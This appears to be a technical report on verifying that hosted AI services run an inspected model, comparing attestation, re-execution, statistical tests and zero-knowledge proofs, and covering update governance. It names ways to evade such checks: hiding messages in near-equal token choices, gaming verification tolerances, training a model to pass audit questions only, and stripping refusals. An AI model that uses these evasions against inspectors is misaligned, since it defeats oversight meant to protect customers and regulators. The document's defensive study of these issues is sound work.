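| Mixed track record | Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated leading companies' protections, though some products have improved |
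| Weak security practices | Chipmakers rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their products, and major AI chips lack a region reserved for security functions |
| Speed against security | Stronger protection can slow a chip or delay its release |
| Untrusted supply chains | The checking state may distrust the designer, the manufacturer or both |
| Untrusted surroundings | The operator may control both the building and the network |
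| Difficulty of repair | Owners usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture |

More money and effort could improve the hardware's track record and its makers' security practices. By Intel's count, researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's enclaves and related security hardware in 2024. This is partly a good sign, because it shows that people are looking for flaws. But when Baker and colleagues wrote, NVIDIA had no programme to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and companies that had one rarely offered more than $100,000, far less than a government could spend on forging a treaty report.

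Because the chip that runs the AI model also produces the evidence about it, a change to the security features can delay the whole product or make it slower. Repair can also be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

They conclude that without a major effort, on-chip methods "will likely have irreparable design flaws that allow them to be circumvented". They consider this most likely for complex or changing mechanisms. Hashing a weight file when a server starts is simpler than monitoring everything a chip does, so it may give attackers fewer opportunities. But it still relies on the signing key, which TEE.fail attacked without needing a flaw in the weight-checking software.

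Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing features might prove secure enough despite these challenges, but they wrote in July 2025, three months before researchers disclosed TEE.fail. The case for relying on current processors against an operator with physical access is now considerably weaker.

### Vetting and sampling the chips together

States that don't trust each other's chips could examine them together. Baker and colleagues propose that the designer disclose the relevant parts of the design, and that both sides then check whether the manufactured chips match the disclosed design and whether that design is free of back doors.

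To check that chips were manufactured as designed, inspectors would pick some at random, remove their layers one at a time, scan each layer with a powerful microscope and compare the images with the design. The semiconductor industry already uses such methods to investigate faulty chips and patent disputes, but they destroy the chip and take a long time. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers. Inspectors could save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, but a complete scan would then take up to 100 copies, which would cost up to $3 million at $30,000 per chip. They could also save time by scanning only the part that handles security.

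Random sampling of chips, like random sampling of weight files, can easily miss a rare alteration. If 5% of chips had a hidden circuit, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one chip in a shipment of 10,000 were altered, the chance would be 0.6%. Yet one compromised signing key may be enough to forge reports for many servers. Sampling also can't detect an operator who steals a key without altering the chip. Detecting that kind of theft calls for tamper-evident cases, cameras and repeated inspections throughout the chip's working life.

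Hidden flaws in the design are harder to rule out. Experts from both sides could search the design for them, and for small, simple parts they could try to prove mathematically that the circuit does only what its specification allows. A complete GPU is far too complex for such a proof today, so Baker and colleagues recommend a small, open security module with a narrow job. They add that inspectors must check that the rest of the chip uses the module, because a designer could include a well-vetted one as a decoy.

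Software poses similar problems, but states have more options. The Linux operating system contains millions of lines of code, and researchers have found over 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. Baker and colleagues interviewed a security expert who was confident that one of these could be suitable for high-stakes use after extensive auditing. An operating system built only to verify compliance with AI rules could also be much smaller than Linux.

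Even with well-vetted chips, the two sides would have to agree on how to generate the keys without the designer keeping a copy, and how to stop the designer from approving malicious firmware later. Baker and colleagues suggest a way to revoke misused keys. The two sides could also produce the reference values together by simulating an approved start-up in a protected environment, so that neither has to accept the designer's figures.

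Disclosing its designs would hurt a company such as NVIDIA commercially. Baker and colleagues suggest that better product security might partly offset the harm, and that thieves may already have taken much of the valuable information. But a company that expects to lose its advantage over Chinese competitors will probably resist disclosure, and its government may support the company.

Separate monitoring devices would be easier to vet than AI chips. Both states could use the same simple, open design and watch the devices being made. Each would also need assurance that the devices weren't built for spying or sabotage, so the parties could keep them off the internet, limit what data they send, and take apart a random sample.

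### How soon could states rely on it?

Scher and Thiergart gave a more hopeful estimate in November 2024 for proving that a deployed model is the one that was evaluated. The method they considered has enclaves hash the weights and code during both evaluation and deployment. They rated its feasibility as medium and estimated that development would take one to four years. They called the technology very close to ready and thought researchers already knew how to solve the problem in principle.

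Scher and Thiergart disagree with RAND's verdict less than they appear to. They also expected well-resourced states to try to cheat, and they were unsure whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough or whether states would need new ones. They expected reliable proof to take several years if current chips had unfixable flaws. The lack of real-world testing worried them more than any particular weakness.

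Almost two years of their estimated period have passed, and the basic function has advanced roughly as they hoped. NVIDIA's enclaves, which then worked with only one GPU, now support eight, and researchers have built prototypes that connect an audit to a served answer. Security against the machine's owner has progressed less, because TEE.fail exposed a weakness that Intel can't repair in its existing processors. A version that protects customers from a dishonest data-centre host could therefore arrive within that period, but one that satisfies a rival state probably requires new hardware or outside control of the building.

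Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. International inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and observe evaluations without waiting for a new processor. Getting a government to admit inspectors to its most valuable data centres would be difficult, because they might learn secrets or interfere with equipment. Baker and colleagues recommend having representatives of the inspected state accompany the inspectors throughout the visit, as in nuclear arms control.

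## Can the claim be checked without trusting the hardware?

A state that doubts the chip's designer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's signature. Guards and cameras can keep an operator away from the chip's secrets, but they don't address this doubt. The state can instead repeat the operator's calculations on its own machine, look for statistical differences in the service's answers, or ask for a mathematical proof that an answer follows from the inspected weights.

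### Running the request again

In re-execution, the operator records the requests it receives and the answers it returns, and an inspector later picks some at random. The inspector loads the weights on a machine it trusts, checks their hash against the snapshot's, runs the same requests and compares the results with the recorded answers. If the Singapore host had served a cheaper model, many of the answers would differ.

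Answers from the right model can differ too. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts with random sampling turned off, and the hosts' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times without random sampling, produced 80 different answers.

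The cause is rounding. GPUs store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the steps. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because the computer rounds 100.4 down each time, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU splits each long addition into parts, and the order in which it combines them depends on the chip, the software version and the batch size (how many requests it processes at once). If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

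Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that an inspector can predict these errors. On NVIDIA GPUs with unmodified software, repeated runs under the same conditions usually gave identical results down to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models with integer-quantised weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. To reproduce a result, the inspector needs a record of:

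- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format that the service used
- how the operator divided the model among its GPUs
- the version of every piece of software, including custom code
- the batch size at each step

This list covers only rounding. To reproduce the answer itself, the inspector also needs the complete input, the sampling settings and the seed. Most of this stays fixed while a service runs. The batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one whole number per step.

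The inspector doesn't need the same GPUs, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates their rounding on an ordinary processor. In tests with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the program's results for the feed-forward part of a layer matched those of four types of NVIDIA GPU bit for bit. For the more complicated attention part, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers in a test with 4,000 tokens. A state could therefore use its own processors to check work done on American GPUs.

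So far, the program handles only NVIDIA GPUs and dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Most leading models are mixtures of experts, which use only some. Cankaya expects the method to extend to these models, several of which gave identical results in repeated runs on GPUs. On the newest GPU type tested, some short requests used secret NVIDIA code that the program doesn't yet imitate.

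Checking a sample of records takes little computing power. If an operator falsified 0.1% of its records, a random sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could do the checking for a large service, however many requests it handles. This estimate is a calculation for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, not a trial result.

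Exact matching can also expose hidden work, because secretly adding requests to a batch may change the rounding in the declared ones' results. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size made no difference when the GPU was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, so extra requests could go unnoticed. They could also go unnoticed if the operator uses software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. DeepSeek developed such software for its V4 models and reports little loss of speed. If the Singapore host used it, the inspector wouldn't need to know the batch sizes but couldn't check them from the results either.

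### Accepting a close match

An inspector who lacks a complete record can accept small differences. Karvonen and colleagues do this by having the operator and the inspector use the same seed. The software adds a random number *g*, scaled by the temperature *T*, to each token's score *z*, then picks the token with the highest total. Because the seed fixes the random numbers, the inspector can calculate how far the operator's token fell short of the expected one:

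gap = (z_expected + T · g_expected) − (z_operator + T · g_operator)

If both machines pick the same token, the gap is zero. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the machines agreed on over 98% of tokens. When they disagree, rounding errors usually produce small gaps, while a different model produces larger ones. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest servers. With 300 tokens, this comparison almost perfectly separated 4-bit copies from the originals.

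The only additional data the inspector needs from the operator is the seed. For an open model, the Brazilian customer could use the method today by asking the host to turn off random sampling, which makes a shared seed unnecessary. The inspector can also process the finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it. However, accepting more kinds of hardware widens the range of results an honest operator could produce. With a 30-billion-weight model on two types of GPU, a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect.

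*TOPLOC* (2025) compares numbers from inside the model instead of tokens. For every 32 tokens, the operator stores a 258-byte record of the largest values in the model's final layer. The paper reports that the method detected every change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, however, say that TOPLOC's single threshold fails to catch quantisation.

They also point out a more basic weakness. An operator could generate an answer with any model, run the text through the genuine one and record the resulting values. The record would match even though the genuine model never chose those words. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model on strangers' computers, used TOPLOC with separate checks on sampling. Its checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation, and contributors lost rewards for invalid work.

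An operator could exploit any tolerance to hide messages in the choice between nearly equal tokens, or to make small software changes that free up computing time. These risks matter more for a treaty than for a customer who suspects a host of cheating to save money.

### Network taps and jointly secured clusters

Re-execution alone doesn't reveal requests that the operator left out of its records. It also requires the operator to show somebody its customers' conversations and, for a closed model, its weights. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, addresses both problems for rival states:

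1. Devices called network taps hash all data entering or leaving a group of AI servers. Only the hashes go to the inspecting state, and the operator keeps the data.
2. The inspecting state later picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data, along with the details needed to repeat the work.
3. The data go into an isolated cluster inside the operator's data centre. It contains three sets of machines, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, and each set repeats the work separately.
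4. A result leaves the cluster only if all three sets agree. Both states can see exactly what leaves.

An operator that can't supply data matching a hash fails the check. If the repeated work gives a different result, the two states investigate whether the cause was a fault or a false record. They also investigate if the machines disagree with one another.

Neither state has to trust the other's processors. A false result could leave only if an attacker made all three sets of machines produce it. Each state can also use ordinary GPUs for the heavy computing, supervised by a small, simple device that it trusts. The device gives the GPU the recorded inputs but not the claimed result, so a sabotaged GPU can't copy it. The parts that both states must inspect are simple, such as splitters made of fused glass fibres that send the same light to both sides.

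*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a design for the tap itself. If the declared work accounts for all the traffic the tap recorded, the inspecting state can conclude that the cluster did no undeclared work. This check would expose a router that sent some requests to a cheaper model in the same cluster, but not a data centre without taps. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but may reveal less.

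The plan still depends on physical security. Guards and cameras would have to watch the taps, the cables and everyone who enters, and sensors would have to detect hidden radio or sound signals. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The complete design exists only on paper, and Cankaya published it to attract criticism. Engineers don't yet know, for example, whether an operator could account for all the traffic leaving a real AI cluster, much of which has nothing to do with answering prompts.

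### Testing the answers from outside

Statistical tests need no cooperation from the operator. A tester sends prompts to the service and compares the answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. The Brazilian customer could do this without telling the Singapore host.

Cai and colleagues found in April 2025 that such tests often failed. One test judged whether two collections of answers came from the same source, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For smaller models, its detection rate for 8-bit copies was usually about 5%, no better than chance. It worked better for models with 70 billion weights, but did no better than chance if the host used the 8-bit copy for only 20% of requests. Exam questions didn't help much either, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%.

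Asking the model for its name is even less reliable, because the host can put a false name in the system prompt. Log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token was, gave much stronger evidence, but many hosts don't provide them, and a dishonest host could stop providing them.

Newer tests are more sensitive. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested real hosts of two model families. Its method kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all 26 ordinary honest services, and a few hundred queries were enough to detect substitution that affected 10% of requests. Each test cost cents in fees, but the tester also needed a few minutes of GPU time to score the answers with a local copy of the model.

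The number of queries depends on whether the substitute ever gives itself away. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers answers that the claimed model would almost never give. If the host sends a share ε of requests to the substitute, and a fraction *q* of the substitute's answers are revealing, then the chance of finding one in *m* queries is at least

P = 1 − (1 − εq)ᵐ.

Suppose one in five of the substitute model's answers reveals the substitution. A tester then needs about 150 queries for a 95% chance of catching a host that diverts 10% of its traffic to the substitute, and about 1,500 if the host diverts 1%. If the substitute resembles the real model so closely that no single answer reveals the substitution, the number of queries grows with the inverse square of the diverted share, so going from 10% to 1% would take about 100 times as many queries instead of 10 times.

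### Why an honest host can look dishonest

All these tests compare the service with a reference, but an honest host may not run the model the way the tester expects. *CertClaim* (Lu and colleagues, November 2026) examined an honest service that had switched off the reasoning mode of Qwen3.5-27B, which the model's settings allow. Three published tests rejected the service every time, although the weights hadn't changed.

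Lu and colleagues saw the same effect with their own evidence. They wrongly rejected 68.6% of honest services when they compared them only with the default configuration. In their tests of open models, the average false-alarm rate based on the assistant's behaviour rose from 23.7% to 37.0% when they used four batches of tasks instead of one. More data makes a test better at detecting any difference, including a permitted one.

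Making the test more tolerant doesn't solve the problem. When Lu and colleagues set the tolerance just wide enough for every permitted configuration to pass, the test detected only about a quarter of substitutes. It missed all three altered copies of Qwen3.5-27B, including the one that had its refusals removed.

CertClaim instead compares the service with reference answers for every permitted configuration, a list that Lu and colleagues call a deployment contract. This reduced false rejections for Qwen3.5-27B to 1.4%. Averaged across all experiments, CertClaim ranked a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service over 99% of the time, compared with less than 77% for earlier methods.

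The reference answers come from the public weights for an open model and from the developer's own service for a closed one. CertClaim can therefore show that a reseller's "Claude" differs from Anthropic's, but not that Anthropic's differs from the version an inspector tested. An inspector could save answers from that version for later comparison, but the developer might learn to recognise the prompts used.

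The operator can also help by adding a signal to the model's output. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, have an auditor train small adapters that make each model use certain words more often when it summarises its reasoning. Someone with the secret key can detect this pattern, but it shows only that the expected model wrote the summary. A different model may have written the answer.

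### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For an AI service, the statement would be that the operator has weights matching a given commitment, and that running the agreed model with those weights on the customer's prompt produces the answer the customer received. If an inspector has confirmed that the commitment belongs to the snapshot, the customer can check that the answer came from that snapshot without having the weights or trusting a chip.

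*NanoZK* (2026) constructs such a proof one layer at a time:

1. The operator publishes a Merkle root of the weights.
2. For each layer, it proves that the output follows from the layer's input and its weights, and that those weights belong under the published root.
3. Each layer's proof contains a commitment to its input and another to its output. The output commitment of one layer must equal the input commitment of the next.
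4. The customer checks the proofs and these connections, from the prompt to the answer.

Checking can be much faster than repeating the calculation. Suppose a layer multiplies two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 4,096 rows and columns, and the operator claims that the product is *C*. Calculating *C* in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

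C · r = A · (B · r),

which takes about 50 million. A wrong *C* will almost certainly fail. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random checks that don't reveal the tables.

Producing the proof is the slow part. Karvonen and colleagues reported in 2025 that zkLLM, an earlier system, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights. With a separate proof for every token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

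Systems from 2026 are faster, but their published results still cover fairly small models. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) produced proofs for models with up to 8 billion weights in 49.8 to 206.1 seconds, and an auditor could check them in about 2 to 5 seconds. These were reward models, which read a text and return a score instead of writing an answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reached 13 billion weights and took 130.6 seconds to produce a proof for 512 tokens, but it proves steps of training. Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion. At that rate, committing to the weights of Llama-3.1-405B would take 14 to 16 hours, though only once for each version.

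Faster methods check only part of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals those along one path through the model. The customer can check this in about 12 milliseconds. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a pass through a 7-billion-weight model and 2.36 seconds to check it. But the faster method also reveals the weights along the path, which the owner of a closed model may not accept.

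### What a valid proof can miss

Most of these systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because their mathematics can't easily handle a GPU's rounding. The service usually runs the ordinary version, and the two can choose different tokens when the top scores are close. An honest operator may then be unable to prove the answer it gave. Liao and colleagues found that their provable models agreed with the originals on which of two texts was better in 93.5% to 99% of cases.

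*FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song (2026), describes a system meant to prove what the GPU computed. The operator commits to the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, then proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation were correct within normal rounding error. The system needed 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion weights, and only one of its checks has been run on a model with 30 billion. The most efficient system Song knows of is a different one, called FlashProve. Song reports that it takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the server takes to read the same text.

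With Song's default settings, an operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass the check. Song chose this limit to catch operators who save money by replacing or quantising the whole model. The limit is much too loose for safety, because changing a few words at the start can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Lowering it to 10% would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation, and could still miss a change to a few words.

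A correct proof can also belong to the wrong request. Liao and colleagues changed the information identifying which request, model or configuration a generic proof belonged to, and the proof remained valid after all six kinds of change they tried. Their own system rejected the same changes because its proof includes this information. A proof for the Brazilian customer must also identify the customer's request, the inspected weights and the full configuration.

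A model can pass a correctly proven audit and still perform badly later. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied proofs that a secret model has some property, such as high accuracy. By choosing the training data carefully, they made a model that provably scored over 99% on the audit's questions but less than 30% on new questions of the same kind. Many existing schemes allowed this because their guarantees covered only the audit's questions. Luck and colleagues propose a stricter definition of security and a protocol that meets it. Their attack doesn't affect proofs that an answer came from particular weights, but it could make the inspection result for those weights worthless.

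### Choosing a method

For an open model, the Brazilian customer can start with a statistical test and use re-execution if the results look suspicious. A closed model is harder to check when its developer is under suspicion. The developer must either let inspectors re-run its work in a guarded cluster or produce zero-knowledge proofs, which are still too slow for everyday use. Rival states that want evidence before those proofs become fast enough will probably need re-execution with network taps, since attestation relies on chips that at least one of them distrusts.

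| | Attestation | Re-execution | Statistical tests | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must be trusted?** | The chipmaker, the reviewers of the software and whoever has the machine | The inspector's own machine and whoever secures the records | The source of the reference answers | Whoever linked the commitment to the inspected weights; the mathematics and checking software |
| **Access needed** | Signed reports and reference values | Weights, full inputs and details of the hardware and software | Ordinary customer access and a reference model or service | A commitment and a proof for each answer, but no weights |
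| **Cost per answer** | About 1–8% lower throughput in well-configured tests | Almost nothing to record; one more run for each answer checked | Nothing extra for the operator; a few hundred queries per test | Minutes of computing, even for small models |
| **Are prompts and settings covered?** | Yes, if the report or receipt includes them | Yes, if the record includes them | Not directly; a permitted change can look like a substitution | Yes, if the proven statement includes them |
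| **Is routing covered?** | Only if the proof reaches the machine that answers | For recorded requests; taps extend this to all traffic in a cluster | Only for the tester's own requests | For every answer that comes with a proof |

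## What happens to the proof when the model is updated?

Attestation, re-execution, statistical tests and zero-knowledge proofs all compare a service with one snapshot of the model, which the operator will eventually replace. If the Singapore host installs a new release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the hash of the model folder changes and the Brazilian customer's check fails. The check would fail in the same way whether DeepSeek had corrected a typo in the chat template, merged in a small adapter or retrained the whole model.

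The customer needs a list of approved reference values to tell acceptable updates from unacceptable ones, and someone has to decide what each new entry requires.

### How long would the list be?

Anthropic released five models between June 9 and September 28, 2026: Claude Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. That is about one every four weeks. Imagine that Anthropic attested all five and kept them in service for four months. The remaining numbers are assumptions: each model runs in two number formats on three types of hardware, and the serving software has four versions, one for each month. If a single measurement covers both the weights and the software, the list needs

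5 models × 2 formats × 3 hardware types × 4 software versions = 120 reference values.

| Why the value is new | Number | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| A weight file appears for the first time | 10 | A new inspection |
| The same file runs on another type of hardware | 20 | Shorter tests for hardware-specific faults |
| A monthly patch changes the software | 90 | A review of the patch and a check of the answers |

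Only one value in twelve calls for a new inspection, and half of those ten inspections could consist of comparing a converted copy with its original. The 90 values in the last row come from just nine patches, three for each type of hardware. But a customer who sees an unfamiliar hash can't tell which row it belongs to. (The Mythos versions of the Fable models would add configurations to approve but probably no weight files.)

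### Who may change the list?

If the operator alone could add entries, a match would again show only that the machine runs what the operator chose. In Microsoft's CCF, a framework for services that several organisations govern together, a machine with new code can join the service only after the members have voted to trust that version, according to *Common Governance Operations*. For an AI service, the members could include the inspector and foreign regulators. Phala uses designated signers and a waiting period for registering measurements. A change to the waiting period takes effect only after the current period has passed, so nobody can shorten it quickly.

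Voters also need evidence they can check. On the Internet Computer, a blockchain network developed by the DFINITY foundation, reviewers normally rebuild the proposed software and compare its hash with the one in the proposal, as in DFINITY's *Voting is open for a new IC release*. Internet Computer Wiki's *Replica Upgrades* explains that one vote adds a version to the supported list and later votes install it. A list of approved AI model versions could separate the same two decisions, with the inspector approving a version and the operator choosing when to install it. Rebuilding the software doesn't show how a model behaves, so voters would also need the inspector's signed result for each weight file.

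A transparency log should record every change to the list. Apple, for example, gives researchers tools to list its logged releases and verify that the log is consistent. Since nobody can delete a logged entry unnoticed, the members withdraw a value by adding a new entry that cancels it. An operator who controls the network could hide the cancellation by sending customers an old list, so each list should carry a version number and an expiry date. The customer's software should reject a list that has expired or is older than one it has already seen.

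### Two versions in service at once

Operators usually replace a large service's machines gradually. Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* gives an example with three machines:

1. The members register the new version's measurement.
2. The operator adds three machines with the new version, so six are running.
3. The operator retires the three old machines one at a time.
4. The members remove the old measurement from the list.

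The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, recommends the same order in its 2025 guidance, *Confidential Workload Upgrade Governance*. If the old value were removed first, every machine still waiting for its upgrade would fail the customers' checks. If the new version causes problems, the operator restores the old one, and the new value is removed from the list instead.

During the overlap, a conversation may begin on one model and continue on another, and the customer needs receipts to know which model wrote which answer. The inspector has to finish inspecting the new model before the overlap begins, even if the operator plans to try it on only 1% of requests, because the customers who send those requests also rely on the list. The overlap also needs an end date, because otherwise the operator could keep the old model running on a few machines for years and still pass every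 check.

### Going back to a flawed version

A snapshot can pass inspection in June and then turn out to have a serious weakness in August. Its hash and inspection result are still genuine, so an operator could go back to running it, perhaps because it is cheaper.

AMD designed its signing keys to prevent this kind of rollback for firmware. As Shen and Qin explain, each firmware component has a security version number from 0 to 255. The chip starts with a secret for the highest number and hashes it repeatedly to get the lower ones:

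secret(i − 1) = Hash(secret(i))

Firmware with version number 7 receives secret(7). It can compute secret(6) but would have to reverse the hash function to get secret(8). Outdated firmware therefore can't sign reports as if it were newer. Shen and Qin's attack defeated this protection on one generation of processors. The relying party also has to set a minimum version. Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide* describes how CCF checks machines trying to join against a table that lists the minimum firmware version for each processor model.

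Weight files have no built-in order of this kind. You can't tell from two hashes which model is newer, so the list has to record the order, along with any withdrawals.

An unchanged model can also lose its audit certificate, because revoking a chip's firmware invalidates the certificates that Imamura proposes. If all ten weight files in the example had been audited on the same firmware version, one revocation would cancel all ten results.

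### When a security patch can't wait

Patching the serving software changes its measurement. Until somebody approves the new value, the operator must either keep running software with a known flaw or let its customers' checks fail. New Zealand's GCSB, an intelligence agency that sets security rules for the government, requires both quick patching and prior approval. Its *Product Patching and Updating* (2025) requires agencies to install critical patches on classified systems within two days, but forbids them to patch high-assurance products until GCSB has approved the patch.

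Publishing a patch for review is also risky, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. DFINITY's *Security Patch Policy and Procedure* therefore asks voters to approve the hash of the patched software before they can see the code. Voters can't check the hash until DFINITY reveals the details, 10 days after the whole network has the patch.

Voters have to trust DFINITY until it publishes the code for a fix, and practice has varied. In DFINITY's *NNS Update Jan 23, 2024* (2024), the foundation published the code for an urgent fix less than an hour after releasing the fix. In the discussion of another fix, DFINITY's *Security hotfix*, a reviewer cited the policy itself as the reason for voting in favour. DFINITY's *NNS Update* (2025) announced a proposal containing a security-related fix and said the foundation planned to vote on it the same day.

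An AI list could include provisional entries, marked as unreviewed in the log, that would expire after, say, ten days. A reviewer could examine the patch confidentially during that time. Under the EU's security certification scheme, a certificate can include an approved patch management procedure, so evaluators can assess how a company handles patches before it needs to issue one (European Commission, 2025).

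Provisional entries should cover only software, because otherwise an operator could introduce a new model as an urgent fix. Fixing a flaw in the weights, such as a newly discovered jailbreak, may require retraining the model, and the retrained model needs its own inspection. For flaws without a patch, GCSB suggests measures such as disabling the affected function or filtering inputs. An inspector could approve such a restricted configuration in advance, and the operator could switch to it during the inspection of the new weights.

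Operators might repair a running machine through a remote login, which leaves the launch measurement unchanged. Apple bans such access, even during severe incidents.

### Carrying an inspection result across a change

Certifiers of security products have long had to decide whether a certificate still holds after an update. Under the international Common Criteria scheme, developers describe the effects of a change in an impact analysis report. The scheme's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) sets out the report's contents. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) classifies a change as minor if it doesn't weaken the certificate's assurance. A change that may weaken it is major and should lead to a new evaluation. The regulation's examples of major changes include fixes for exploitable vulnerabilities, which are often the most urgent patches.

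The regulation also warns that several minor changes can add up to a major one. Japan's IPA, a government-backed IT agency, therefore tells developers who make repeated changes to assess the total difference from the originally certified version. The same precaution would suit AI models. If an inspector accepted a drop of one percentage point in the refusal rate with each monthly update, the total drop could reach 12 points in a year. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* adds that a maintained certificate gives no assurance against attacks discovered since the original evaluation.

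All these rules depend on the developer being able to say what a change affects. A programmer can often trace which functions use an altered line of code, but nobody can reliably trace what an altered weight affects in a model with billions of weights. Some technical records do narrow down what has changed.

One such record shows how the new weights came from the old ones. In the system built by Chantasantitam and colleagues, an enclave carries out the fine-tuning and signs the hashes of everything that went into it and of the result:

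(h_old, h_tokenizer, h_method, h_settings, h_data) → h_new

Together with a receipt, this record lets a customer trace an answer to the inspected snapshot. An inspector who has the training data can confirm that the developer used only that data. The record is just as valid when the training is harmful. If Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish had removed Llama 2's safeguards inside such an enclave, the enclave would have signed an accurate record of the process.

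Measuring code and weights separately makes the list much shorter. The example would need 10 weight hashes and 12 software measurements (four versions for each of three hardware types), or 22 entries instead of 120. After a monthly patch, the customer could see that the weights were still the inspected ones. But new code can change the answers the same weights produce, as happened with Anthropic's sampling fault. The 22 entries would also permit all 120 combinations of weights and software, including any that nobody had tested.

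Merkle trees can show which part of the weights changed if the inspector publishes a separate root for each layer. Suppose an update to a 140 GB model with 80 layers changes only one layer. The other 79 roots still match, and the inspector needs to compare less than 2 GB of weights. The trees have to follow the boundaries between layers. If a tree is built over fixed 4 KB blocks instead, adding a few bytes to the file header shifts all the data after it and changes almost every block's hash, even though the weights are the same.

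A change to one layer can still have a large effect, because every later layer works on that layer's output. Suppose each layer could enlarge an incoming difference by at most 50%. A difference that arose in the first layer would then pass through 79 more, and the only guaranteed limit on its final size would be

1.5⁷⁹ ≈ 80 trillion times the original difference.

Real differences are usually far smaller, but an inspector can't certify a model based on what usually happens. The number of altered layers is also a poor guide because changing many of them may have little detectable effect on the model's answers. Converting a model to 8 bits changes the stored weights throughout, but Cai and colleagues' classifiers couldn't distinguish the converted models' answers from the originals'.

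### What the inspector still has to do

These records can't establish an upper limit on how much the model's behaviour has changed, so new weights need a new inspection. Binding the service to a weight hash doesn't shorten that inspection, but it lets anyone who checks detect an unannounced update. Outsiders otherwise have to infer a change from the model's answers, as Dittmar and colleagues did with Apple's model.

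The inspector can reuse its software and some of its questions. It also needs new questions, because the developer may have trained the new model on the old ones. The inspector also has to look for attacks that didn't exist at the previous inspection.

At Anthropic's recent pace of releases, inspections could easily fall behind. If each inspection took six weeks and a single team did them one at a time, the five models released since June 9 would keep the team busy until at least January 2027. By then, Sonnet 5.5 would have been in use for more than three months. More teams or access to the weights before release would help. Otherwise, the operator has to delay the new model or offer it beside an older, inspected one, with a list entry marking the new one as awaiting inspection. A hospital could then set its software to refuse the uninspected model, while a programmer who wanted the newest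 model could accept it.
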